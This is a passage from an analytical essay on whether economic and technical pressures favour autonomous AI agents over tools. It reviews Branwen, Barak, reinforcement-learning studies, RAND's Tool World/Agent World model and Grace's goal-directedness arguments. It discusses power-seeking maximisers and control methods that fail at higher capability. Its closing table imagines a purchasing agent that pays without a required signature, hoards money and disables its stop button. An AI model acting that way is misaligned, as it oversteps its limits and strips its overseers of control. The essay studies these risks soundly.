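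Carlsmith also doubts what tasks other than driving require. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level systems had reached in 2021. He could not tell whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft were planning.

Another gap in the argument is that a chief executive with good tools is already a planner with a broad view. Carlsmith shows that somebody or something has to plan, but we need the argument about cost to show that a machine will replace the person who does it now. He makes that link himself, expecting pressure towards more complete automation as systems get faster and more sophisticated and people increasingly slow them down.

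However, the cost incentive to remove people is weakest for strategic decisions, the kind of work that the strong claim is about. These decisions are few, mistakes are expensive, and a day's delay seldom matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a board spends $5,000 of its time reviewing a plan that would lose $10 million if it were wrong. Dropping the review pays only if it raises the chance of such a mistake by less than 0.05 percentage points. The incentive could grow if rivals began to act so quickly that a day's delay did matter, or if the systems became so much better than the board that its review no longer improved the plan.

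In the second case, the board might stay on for legal reasons or out of habit. Carlsmith notes that people can do parts of an otherwise automated process and act as a check on it, for example by judging whether a plan is legal and ethical. He adds that if their part doesn't constrain what the whole system does, it may make no difference whether a person or a machine does it.

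## Whether systems that act also learn and reason better

A buyer with plenty of reviewers and no deadline has little to gain from removing human review. In the second half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that even this buyer has a reason to choose an agent, because systems trained to act also become better at predicting and reasoning and so would outperform tools when the buyer only wants answers.

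### What counts as an action

Branwen uses the word "action" very broadly. In his sense, a neural network acts when it selects which part of an image to examine closely or how long to compute before answering. Training also involves actions, such as choosing which examples to use next and how much to adjust the network after each error. Choosing the network's size and layout is another action, and another program could learn to do it. A finished system can also act by looking something up in a database or running an experiment. A system that learns to make these choices well should get more out of the same data and computing.

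His best example is AlphaGo. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games, which is a tool's task, and it reached the level of a professional. It then played against itself, tried positions that no human record contained, and became better than any person. Human records have gaps because good players avoid terrible moves, so a network trained only on those records can respond badly to strategies that no sensible player would try, such as copying every move.

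Much of the rest of the list has little to do with acting without a person's approval. Language models that only display text also give some parts of their input more weight than others. A program that picks training examples for an image classifier does not enable the finished classifier to act. The list is good evidence that well-chosen data and computation help a system learn, but weaker evidence that the system must be free to act in the world.

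### Choosing the next measurement

One of Branwen's examples comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which data point to learn from next. He cites a 2010 survey by Burr Settles to show how much this can help on a simple problem.

An engineer wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature above which a seal fails. She knows it lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If she has to choose all her tests in advance, she needs 999 of them, at 1 degree, 2 degrees and so on. If she can see each result before choosing the next test, she can start at 500. If the seal fails there, she tries 250 next, and if it holds, she tries 750. Each test halves the remaining range, so after *n* tests it is 1,000/2ⁿ degrees wide. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

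Finding the limit to within a tenth of a degree would take 9,999 fixed tests but only 14 adaptive ones. In general, narrowing the range to a fraction ε of its original width takes about 1/ε fixed tests or log₂(1/ε) adaptive ones.

Real problems are rarely this simple. If a test sometimes gives the wrong result, the engineer has to repeat tests, because one early error would send her into the wrong half of the range. Branwen also mentions adaptive designs that gain 50% or more over spreading measurements evenly, which is useful but far less than a hundredfold saving. Adaptive testing can be slower too, because the engineer must wait for each result before choosing the next test, whereas she could run all 999 fixed tests at once if she had enough seals.

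A tool could tell the engineer to try 250 degrees next, and she would get the full benefit of adaptive testing. Karnofsky similarly suggested that a tool could recommend what data to collect. She could approve ten tests in a few minutes, but nobody could approve the millions of choices in a large training run. A program has to make those alone, though it can do so without controlling anything except the training data.

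### The superset proof

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. Tools are therefore a subset of agents, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and it can do better where actions help.

This compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a developer can build only what her data and computing budget allow. A student who may take any course could learn as much mathematics as one who may take only mathematics, but after a year the second student may well know more of it. Similarly, an agent has to use some of its training to learn when not to act. Branwen's proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn this and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. He also concedes that someone could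 accept the proof and still think that agents and tools end up equally intelligent.

He also acknowledges that agents are harder to build, that training them can take much more computing, and that they may need either more or less data. He expects them to be capable of more in the end, and their lead to grow as hardware improves and tasks get harder. Even so, he calls reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

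Reinforcement learning is difficult partly because it provides so little feedback. A network learning to predict text gets a correction for every token, which is a word or piece of a word, but a network learning by reinforcement to solve a mathematics problem may write several thousand tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

### Planners that nobody ordered

Developers might end up with planners even if acting doesn't make systems more intelligent, because one general planner may be the cheapest system to adapt to many jobs. Carlsmith can imagine developers training such planners together in simulated worlds so that they can learn a new job from a few examples.

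Developers have since followed half of this path. They build one general system and adapt it, but its general skill comes largely from predicting text. Carlsmith allowed for this possibility in a footnote about the language model GPT-3. He also noted that training on internet text is a poor way to limit a system's understanding of its own situation. That seems right, since a model that learns from much of the internet will learn about computers, companies and off switches.

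Training a system for something else could also teach it to plan, and this is more likely the more planning helps with the task. The usual analogy is natural selection, which favoured whatever reproduced and eventually produced people, who make plans. Carlsmith warns that developers may be unable to tell whether a system has learned to plan. He adds that a system might infer strategically important facts from data that looked harmless, and that several modules might together behave like an agent even though nobody designed them to.

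Branwen thought the danger of a tool planning internally was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Imitation is weaker evidence of that danger than actual planning would be, because a model can write what an agent would write without pursuing a goal of its own. But it suggests that a developer who wants an agent can get much of the necessary behaviour from a predictor.

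### The intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) argues that large predictive models give us a reason to separate intelligence from agency. Someone driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, and the forklift has no destination of its own. Barak thinks a large predictive model can likewise supply intelligence to its user, whether a person or an agent built on top of the model.

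He estimated that 99.9% of the computing behind a model like GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict text, and the rest went into a light "adapter" that turned the predictor into a chatbot. He argued that it would be hard to do most of the training through action and reward instead. Training on a fixed body of text allows trillions of small corrections, and a system that had to act and wait for a reward each time would get through far fewer.

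Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, so he disagrees with Branwen mainly about where their ability comes from. A commenter replied that predictors are very easy to turn into agents and that competition pushes developers to do it. Barak and the commenter could both be right. If turning a predictor into an agent takes little work, anyone with a good predictor can do it, which supports the economic argument for agents. But a company that sells the same predictor as a tool can then offer nearly as much intelligence, and its customers give up only the wages and time an agent would save them.

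The 99.9% figure is a share of computing, and a small share of it could produce much of the useful ability. The figure also dates from 2023, before developers made reinforcement learning a standard way to train models to reason.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a predictor

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, drew wide attention to that kind of training. The developer starts with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text, and has it attempt mathematics or programming problems many times. A program checks each answer, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In DeepSeek's "zero" version, the base model begins this process without first studying worked solutions. Many people believed that this training gave models new methods of reasoning, much as AlphaGo had gone beyond the human games it learned from.

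If they were, that would support Branwen. If the training only made the base model's existing good answers more frequent, Barak's view would fit better. The usual score, the share of problems solved in one attempt, can't distinguish these cases. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% of attempts to 50%. That looks like a new ability, but the base model would already have had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Better evidence of a new ability would be the trained model solving a problem that the base model never solves, however often it tries.

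Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with reinforcement-trained models from several families in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

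Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, since bad reasoning sometimes produces the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 problems it rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the problems.

Yue and colleagues got a different result when a small model learned from solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written. This model beat its base even when both had many attempts. They conclude that learning from a stronger teacher can add new reasoning, while current reinforcement learning does not. However, the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning and was much larger, so we can't tell from this result where the teacher's extra ability came from.

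A model that gives good answers more often is still worth a lot to a buyer. A base model's one success in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. A program can do this for code by testing each attempt, but nobody wants to read 256 drafts of a contract to find the good one.

### Later evidence on both sides

Most newer studies of mathematics and physics have found that reinforcement learning gives a model few abilities it didn't already have. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty published models with the models their developers had started from. Part of the improvement came from finishing answers within the length limit, since an unfinished answer scores zero. At tight limits, this accounted for 82% of the change in score. Where the starting model already had room to finish, the trained model was more often right.

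Yang also counted problems that the trained model could solve but the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, and subtracted the cases that went the other way. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four tests. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. But the starting models had already learned from stronger reasoners, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

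Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in an answer the improvement from reinforcement learning arises. They had a base model write the answer but used the reinforcement-trained model's first choice of next token whenever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of tokens. On 120 problems from a difficult American mathematics contest, the base model was right 10.0% of the time, the trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%, so these replacements recovered about nine-tenths of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright" was enough to recover 35%.

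That looks a lot like Barak's thin layer, but a thin layer can have large effects. Each replacement changes what the base model writes next, and the mixture's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Zhang and colleagues also found that fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit, so the trained model's choices at those points matter.

The best recent evidence for Branwen comes from models that can act while they work. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares base and trained models on tasks that require several uses of outside tools. The two did about equally well with few attempts, but the trained model pulled further ahead as the number of attempts grew, possibly because a model that never looks up a necessary fact won't acquire it by trying again. Yue and colleagues found the opposite, and had suggested that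 a lack of such interaction might explain their result. Branwen's argument would predict a gain on these tasks, because the actions bring in information that the model didn't have. The finding covers only one type of task and is, by the paper's account, the first of its kind, so it needs repeating.

Reinforcement can also get stuck when every attempt at a problem fails, because all the attempts receive the same score and training has no better attempt to favour. Developers may be able to fix this. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave the model a little help on problems just beyond its ability, so that some attempts succeeded. The share of problems the model solved within 256 attempts then improved more consistently than with ordinary reinforcement, although the improvement was partly due to the teacher. *Reward Modeling for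 Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that reinforcement mainly sharpens what a base model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

These experiments don't quite test Branwen's claim that acting makes a better predictor. A direct test would take two copies of the same base model and train one by reinforcement in an environment where it can act and the other on more prediction, with the same amount of additional computing for each. Both would then answer new questions without tools. If the first did better, and its lead grew with the amount of additional computing, Branwen would be right. If they did about equally well, an agent's advantage would come from using tools while it works, and it would lose that advantage without them. Yue and colleagues and Yang also studied models with at most 32 billion parameters,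 so their results may not hold for the much larger training runs at leading companies.

### Tools trained by reinforcement

Even if reinforcement learning clearly produced better models, developers would not have to sell agents. Most of the models in these experiments answer a question and stop, which makes them tools by Karnofsky's test. One of Branwen's commercial examples, YouTube's recommendation system, is also a tool by this test. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to take account of what viewers would do later. The project's lead author called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system still only recommends videos, and a person decides what to watch.

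A company that sells tools can therefore use much of the same training as one that sells agents, but its tools may lose some of the safety that made them attractive. Karnofsky's tool did not try to bring about any outcome, but YouTube trained its recommender to influence what people do, and the lead author said it could "lead the users toward a different state". A developer who wants a system without such aims, as Bengio does with Scientist AI, needs another way to make it as reliable as reinforcement learning would.

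## How large the economic gain from autonomy could be

The savings from removing a reviewer or a clerk are easy to calculate for one task, but they don't show how much a whole economy would gain if firms could let AI act without people. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, is the most direct attempt to estimate that gain. It simulates two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045, a "Tool World" where AI only assists people and an "Agent World" where it can also replace them. Both are deliberate extremes, meant to put bounds on what might happen rather than to forecast it.

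### Tool World and Agent World

Both economies start with the same output, capital, population and technology. Output in Tool World is

*Y* = *K*ᵅ(*AL*)¹⁻ᵅ

where *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. The exponent α is 0.35, so 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35%, while 1% more workers or 1% better technology raises it by about 0.65%.

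Agent World has a second kind of worker:

*Y* = *K*ᵅ(*A*(*L* + ω*N*))¹⁻ᵅ

Here *N* is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of people whose work each agent can do. Suppose there are as many agents as human workers and ω is 1. The economy then has twice as much labour, and with the same capital and technology it produces 2^0.65, or 1.57, times as much. If each agent instead does the work of ten people, the economy has eleven times as much labour and produces 4.75 times as much.

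The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware, *C*:

*N* = χ*C*

where χ is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. This rule is the main source of fast growth. Firms invest part of their output in hardware, the hardware runs more agents, and the agents produce more output to invest. The human population grows by only 0.5–0.7% a year, however much anyone invests.

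Hardware also gets 15% cheaper every year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much of it in 2045 as in 2025. After a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper. In the strongest version it rises in proportion, so a dollar of hardware in 2045 supports more than 600 times as many agents as in 2025. Sytsma calls this self-replication, although the equations don't represent agents building other agents.

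Technology improves through research:

yearly increase in *A* = λ*RA*ᵠ

*R* is the amount of research effort, and λ is set so that technology initially improves at about its actual rate, 0.9% a year. In Tool World, *R* is between 1.1 and 1.9 times the number of human researchers, because each of them has AI assistance. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, so *R* can grow with the stock of hardware. The exponent φ governs how existing knowledge affects the discovery of new ideas. (The explanation of φ doesn't match the equation. In the text a positive φ makes new ideas harder to find as knowledge accumulates, while in the equation as printed a higher φ makes them easier to find.)

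Sytsma grades the evidence behind each assumption. The main ones are:

| Assumption | Value or range | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| α, the weight of capital in production | 0.35 | Well-established |
| Share of output that the economy saves and invests | 20–30% | Well-established |
| Yearly fall in the price of hardware | 15% | Moderately grounded |
| φ | 0.45 | Moderately grounded |
| Extra research output from AI assistance | 10–90% | Weakly grounded |
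| Share of GDP invested in computing hardware | 0.3–10% | Weakly grounded |
| ω, the work of one agent in human workers | 1–10 | Highly speculative |
| Research output of one agent in human researchers | 1–20 | Highly speculative |
| χ, agents per unit of hardware | 0.00001–0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Takeoff year | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |

The well-supported numbers describe ordinary economies. The numbers that separate Agent World from Tool World have little or no evidence behind them, and the study gives two different ranges for one of them, the research output of an agent, which is 1–10 in the text and 1–20 in the table.

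### What a thousand runs produced

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges.

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, output in 2045 is 3.55 times larger in Agent World than in Tool World. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs, hardware is scarce and agents are not much more productive than people.

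The average of 3.55 overstates the gain in a typical run. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy grows by a factor of 1.046²⁰, or 2.46, over twenty years, and Tool World's by 1.02²⁰, or 1.49, so Agent World ends up about 1.7 times as large. Even at the mean growth rates, it ends up only about 2.1 times as large. The reported average is higher because compounding makes Agent World's economy enormous in a few very fast runs, sometimes several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. A single run in which Agent World ended a thousand times larger would add 1 to the average. An economy 70% larger after twenty years would still be a very large gain.

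The value of χ affects the gap more than any other assumption. The share of GDP spent on hardware and how productive agents are at research also matter a lot. Since χ ranges over a factor of a thousand and there is no direct evidence for its value, we can learn little from the model about how large the gap would be.

The gap also varies with the share of researchers who are agents. Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World when agents make up less than 25% of the research workforce, but far faster by 2045 when they make up at least 90%. The study variously gives this larger difference as more than 15, at least 25, and more than 30 percentage points a year. Sytsma suggests that an economy that only partly adopts agents may capture just a fraction of the benefits.

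That conclusion needs care, because the share of agents in research is a result of the model's other assumptions. The share is high in runs where hardware is plentiful and agents are cheap to run, and those economies would grow quickly anyway because agents also work in production. So a government that replaced nine-tenths of its researchers with expensive agents could not expect the same growth.

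### The price of caution and of delay

Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the lost output. The range covers planners with different attitudes to risk. He discounts future output at 8% a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts for about 21 cents in 2025. A planner who dislikes risk more needs a smaller safety benefit, because the few runs with very fast growth add less to Agent World's value to that planner. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 GDP.

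He describes this threshold as relatively modest, which seems right. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 years of GDP, an invented figure that many people would think far too low for human extinction. On a simple calculation of expected cost, Tool World would be the better choice if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by 2.8 percentage points. But a company deciding what to sell would bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe, and its own restraint would not create Tool World if its competitors went ahead.

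Sytsma also calculates that bringing takeoff forward by one year is worth a median of 0.6 times GDP at the 8% discount rate. The value is below 0.2 times GDP in 5% of runs and above 3.8 times GDP in another 5%. He converts the median into about 5% of GDP per month, or $1.4 trillion per month for the United States. He concludes that safety measures that delay takeoff by more than about two years would cost more than 1.2 times GDP, the lowest threshold above.

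Something must be wrong with this comparison, because it implies that a two-year delay loses as much as having no agents at all until 2045. The timing formula adds up every yearly increase in output from just before takeoff onwards, whatever caused it. An economy with no agents and steady growth of 2% a year would score about 0.2, so roughly a third of the median value is growth that would have happened anyway. The two figures also reflect different attitudes to risk, since the threshold of 1.2 is for a very cautious planner and the timing value comes from the median run.

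### How much of the gap comes from the assumptions

Sytsma acknowledges that the number of people limits growth in Tool World by definition. Agent World has no such limit because agents there can replace people perfectly, so no step in any job has to wait for a person. He also assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want, and that displaced workers find other useful things to do without disruption. He accounts for electricity shortages only indirectly, through the wide range for χ.

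The model probably understates the gain from tools, because in its equations they raise output only by helping researchers. A tool that lets a lawyer handle more cases has no direct effect on output. This is a large part of why Tool World ends up only 3% richer than an economy without AI. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14–60% across a range of occupations, but uses them only to set the benefit to research. If tools made every worker 30% more productive, output would rise by about 19% (1.3^0.65 = 1.19) even before firms invested in more capital.

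The model could also underestimate the value of agents, because it stops at 2045 and leaves out the possibility that they will be thousands of times more efficient than people at some tasks. Still, most of its simplifications raise the estimate, which suits a study meant to find the upper bound of that value.

A newer model drops the assumption that agents can replace people perfectly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is linked to the AI developer Anthropic, treat the economy as a set of tasks that depend on each other. Cheap legal research is less useful if the number of court hearings can't increase, for example. In their model, AI can either help a worker with a task (augmentation) or do the task outright (automation). To a first approximation, it raises productivity by

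0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to labour, *m* is the share of work that AI affects, *d* is how often people actually use it for that work, and *a* measures the saving each time. In the middle one of their three scenarios for 2030, these are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45, which gives a gain of about 3%. The formula has no term for how much of the AI use is automation. Making a task cheaper by a given amount adds the same to productivity whether or not a person is still involved.

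Automation raises output further because firms invest in more capital when machines take over tasks. In the middle scenario, where three-quarters of AI use is automation, the paper's first-order formula puts 2030 output about 9% above the path without AI, close to the exact figure of 8.3%. With automation set to zero and everything else unchanged, the same formula gives about 5%. By this estimate, automation adds roughly 4% to output by 2030. This suggests a much smaller advantage than the one in the RAND study, although the two aren't directly comparable because the RAND study's gap opens over twenty years.

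The calculation may understate the value of autonomy, because it assumes AI saves as much on a task with a person involved as without one. The GDPval figures suggest that reviewing every draft uses up much of the saving. Explosive growth is also still possible when tasks depend on each other. In the extreme scenario, which has more capable AI and more automation, output is 32% above the no-AI path by 2030 and growing at 15% a year.

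The two models differ most on research. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, since research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to accumulate. They think this figure is probably a lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. Their projections also end too early to test the acceleration after 2040 that produces the largest numbers in the RAND study.

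*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) supports the direction of the result with a different kind of model. In it, AI that can work alone or give advice produces more output overall than AI that can only give advice, which isn't very surprising, since the first kind can do everything the second can. The model is more informative about who benefits. AI that can only advise tends to help the least knowledgeable people most, while autonomous AI mainly helps the most knowledgeable.

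Any estimate of what autonomy is worth also depends on how much AI in general will affect the economy, and the disagreement about that is much larger. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Korinek's scenarios in other work reach growth of 18% a year. Part of the disagreement is about which jobs AI can do at all.

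### Who collects the gain

The economy's gain from agents is different from the profit of the company that sells them. A common argument for why developers want to build agents is that employers spend far more on labour than on software, so a product that replaces a worker can sell for much more than one that helps her. If an employee costs $60,000 a year, a tool that makes her 20% more productive is worth about $12,000 a year to her employer, while an agent that does the whole job equally well is worth up to $60,000.

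World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. Korinek and colleagues use a labour share of 60% for the United States. If that share held worldwide, replacing 1% of paid work would be worth up to $600 billion a year to the companies selling the AI.

Developers can have this incentive even when the economy gains almost nothing. If the agent in the example rents for $59,000 a year, the employer saves only $1,000, but the $59,000 goes to the agent's suppliers instead of the employee. Likewise, in Korinek and colleagues' model, the whole wage bill for an automated task moves to the owners of capital, however small the saving. In their extreme scenario, income from capital in 2030 is 81% higher than it would have been without AI, while total labour income is only 0.5% higher. Total output therefore understates how much the owners of capital could gain.

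However, developers may not be able to keep this money. If several companies sell equally good agents, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them, and most of the gain goes to customers or to the suppliers of chips and electricity. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025) considers both monopoly pricing and pricing at cost, because the effect on taxes depends on which applies. A developer that expects competition might still invest heavily, hoping to get far enough ahead to charge more.

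The wage-bill argument also understates the value of tools. A tool that lets one employee do the work of two allows the employer to cut a $60,000 job, and its seller can charge for that saving. Employers pay for the reduction in labour, so an agent has an advantage only to the extent that the human work left by a tool limits that reduction, as Amdahl's law describes. On the GDPval figures, a tool that produced perfect drafts instantly would save 73% of the labour even if experts reviewed everything. An agent that needed no review could add only the remaining 27%, which is valuable but much less than the whole wage bill.

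### A model in which the strongest AI is useless to people

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all of this. In its model, people would gain nothing from AI that was far better than they were, because they would never buy from it.

In the model, human or AI traders pass a fixed amount of money among themselves. In each round, a trader can spend money producing things for itself or buying from others, and it keeps the same spending pattern forever. Each trader cares only about its long-run average benefit per round.

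Suppose one person trades with one AI, and the AI spends all its money with her. If she produces everything for herself, she ends up with all the money and gets a benefit of *a* from each dollar. If she buys everything from the AI, she gets a larger benefit, *b*, from each dollar, but on average she holds only half the money. Buying is better only if *b*/2 is at least *a*. An equilibrium is a situation where neither trader could do better by changing its own spending. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that, in any equilibrium, two traders buy from each other only if each at least doubles its benefit per dollar by doing so.

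They then consider two powerful AIs and two people, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. The AIs never buy from the people, so a person who keeps buying from the AIs eventually runs out of money. In equilibrium, people trade only with each other or produce for themselves, so the AIs bring them no benefit.

The result depends heavily on the AIs keeping their own money. When a company owns an agent, the revenue goes to the company, which pays staff, suppliers and shareholders, and those people spend it again. The model also fixes the benefit from each dollar, so a person can't win customers by charging less. In ordinary trade, someone who is worse at everything can still sell what she is least bad at if her price is low enough. The model rules this out because it makes the AIs the better choice for every buyer and doesn't distinguish between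 kinds of product.

The paper averages an agent's benefit over endless rounds, but a firm that expects the agent to pay for itself within a year has little reason to care about that average. The doubling rule also fits poorly with ordinary behavior, since people often change suppliers to save 10%. Cai and colleagues leave different products, discounting and a growing supply of money to future work, and any of these could change the result.

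In the model, very unequal ownership might eventually shrink the market for agents. If the owners of agents received most of the income and bought little from everyone else, other people could run short of money for anything the agents produced. An individual firm would still have little reason to use fewer agents, because it would save the wages itself, while the loss of customers' income would be spread across the whole economy.

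## Which kind of goal-directedness buyers pay for

A firm that rents an agent wants a result, such as a repaired program or a delivered order. The argument for catastrophe holds only if the systems that deliver such results would also gain power their owners never meant them to have. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) objects that people may mean one thing by "goal-directed" when they say the market favours such systems and another when they say such systems are dangerous.

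### Maximising a goal and pursuing it patchily

The clearest dangerous meaning is *utility maximisation*. A utility function *U* gives every possible outcome *o* a number, and a maximiser always takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the system takes that action. A maximiser applies this test to every action it could take, so it has a reason to seize anything that would raise its expected score even slightly. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they have a reason to fight over the energy.

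No real system can do the whole calculation, because it would take far too much computing. Grace therefore calls all real goal-directed systems "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough spectrum. A thermostat is at one end. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system far along the spectrum might keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

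She thinks many useful systems could fall well short of that end. These "weak pseudo-agents" make an outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. For example, a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules would work reliably in ordinary conditions and have no tendency to try stranger methods. She also imagines a system that makes Walmart more profitable by planning strategy and forecasting the market. It does not build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because its designers gave it no such pattern of behaviour.

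It is unclear where current language models belong. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which models' choices fit expected utility maximisation, and other work that casts doubt on whether they have stable preferences. They consider the evidence insufficient even for current models.

### Why buyers might want less of it

Grace argues that buyers value goal-directedness because it saves them from working out how to reach an objective. A weak pseudo-agent saves them some of this work, and a maximiser saves them more. But if maximising a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster at large scale, then at small scale it should lead to everyday trouble, which buyers will notice and dislike. They would then choose the level of agency beyond which the added side effects outweigh the added benefits. Grace expects this level to be higher than would be best for society,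 because some of the side effects fall on other people, but sees no reason to expect it to be very high.

She also notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. This is only partly convincing, since firms pay chief executives a great deal for initiative. But they also constrain those executives with boards, auditors and contracts, which suggests that buyers want both initiative and limits.

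Grace also expects limited demand for agents with very long-term goals, because people often plan years ahead but seldom a century. Short-term goals give an agent less reason to seek power, just as a person who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game raising money for better chess training. But gaining power could still be useful for a goal that spans several years, so limited demand for longer-term goals would reduce the danger without removing it.

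### Hard objectives need unfamiliar methods

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied to Grace in 2022 that the case for risk doesn't need utility maximisation. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, however it works internally. Buyers plainly pay for that. Jenner and Treutlein also apply the definition to a person using a system that only gives advice, since the two together pursue an objective.

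Jenner and Treutlein think the difficulty of the objective matters most. A self-driving car can get from one town to another without doing anything strange. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity has so far failed to do must, almost by definition, find a method nobody has used. They think most such methods include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to keep making objectives harder. For example, an AI that places political advertisements well might win an election safely, but once the other party has one too, the task becomes the harder one of winning against it.

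This is not enough to show that unfamiliar methods will be harmful. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised expert Go players, but the program could only make legal moves. Business has fewer fixed limits of that kind, so an agent looking for unfamiliar methods will find more that break a rule or hurt somebody. How often it would use them depends on its training, what it can access, and how difficult the task is.

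A commenter replied to Jenner and Treutlein that "reliably" already implies control, because a machine that produces a different outcome from the one its buyer asked for is not reliable. The commenter compared AI with cars, which have become much more powerful and also safer. The comparison supports Grace's side, although car crashes are easy to see and governments required many of the safety features. Jenner and Treutlein accept that people will mostly avoid building systems they know will turn out badly. They worry about a slow decline that nobody notices and about control methods that work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail, neither of which would give buyers a reason to stop in time.

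### Agents that imitate their users

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah examined whether people would build goal-directed agents. He thought they would by default, since it is natural to describe what we want from AI as a goal. But the argument from usefulness shows only that a person and an AI together should pursue the person's goals. For example, a person might decide each morning what an agent should do, and the agent might plan only until the evening. Such an agent would be commercially useful without having a long-term aim, though Shah did not claim it would be safe, because a very capable planner could do harm in a day.

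He also doubted that the reinforcement learning of the time would produce an AI chief executive, because training one by trial and error would require many complete careers in the job.

Shah's best-known example is an agent that learns to imitate a person. It acts, so it is not a tool, but Shah did not consider it goal-directed. Critics objected that people are goal-directed. To predict what a person would do in a situation its training examples did not cover, the imitator would seemingly have to plan as that person does. If it could not, it would be useless in new situations.

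Shah replied that such an agent takes its goal from someone else. If the person switches to another aim, the imitator follows, so it has no reason of its own to protect the earlier one. When it is unsure what the person would do with a new resource, it can leave the resource alone or ask. But this works only if the agent keeps learning from the person. A network that stopped learning while its user wanted one thing would probably keep pursuing it after she changed her mind.

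One commenter pointed out that a person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving her aims, whereas a more capable imitator of her only gets better at copying the person she was before. That makes imitation safer but less profitable, since many buyers want an agent because it might do better than their staff.

### A purchasing agent with a stop button

Suppose a company tells an agent to buy 200 laptops for at most $180,000, delivered by 30 June, and gives an office manager a button that stops it. The features that make the agent worth buying can all go too far:

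| Feature | What the company pays for | What it would pay to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Trying other suppliers after a refusal | Paying without a required signature |
| Long horizon | Following the order for two months until delivery | Building up a reserve of money for future orders |
| Initiative | Proposing to split the order between two sellers | Signing a three-year contract nobody asked for |
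| Commitment to the deadline | Warning early that delivery may be late | Disabling the stop button |

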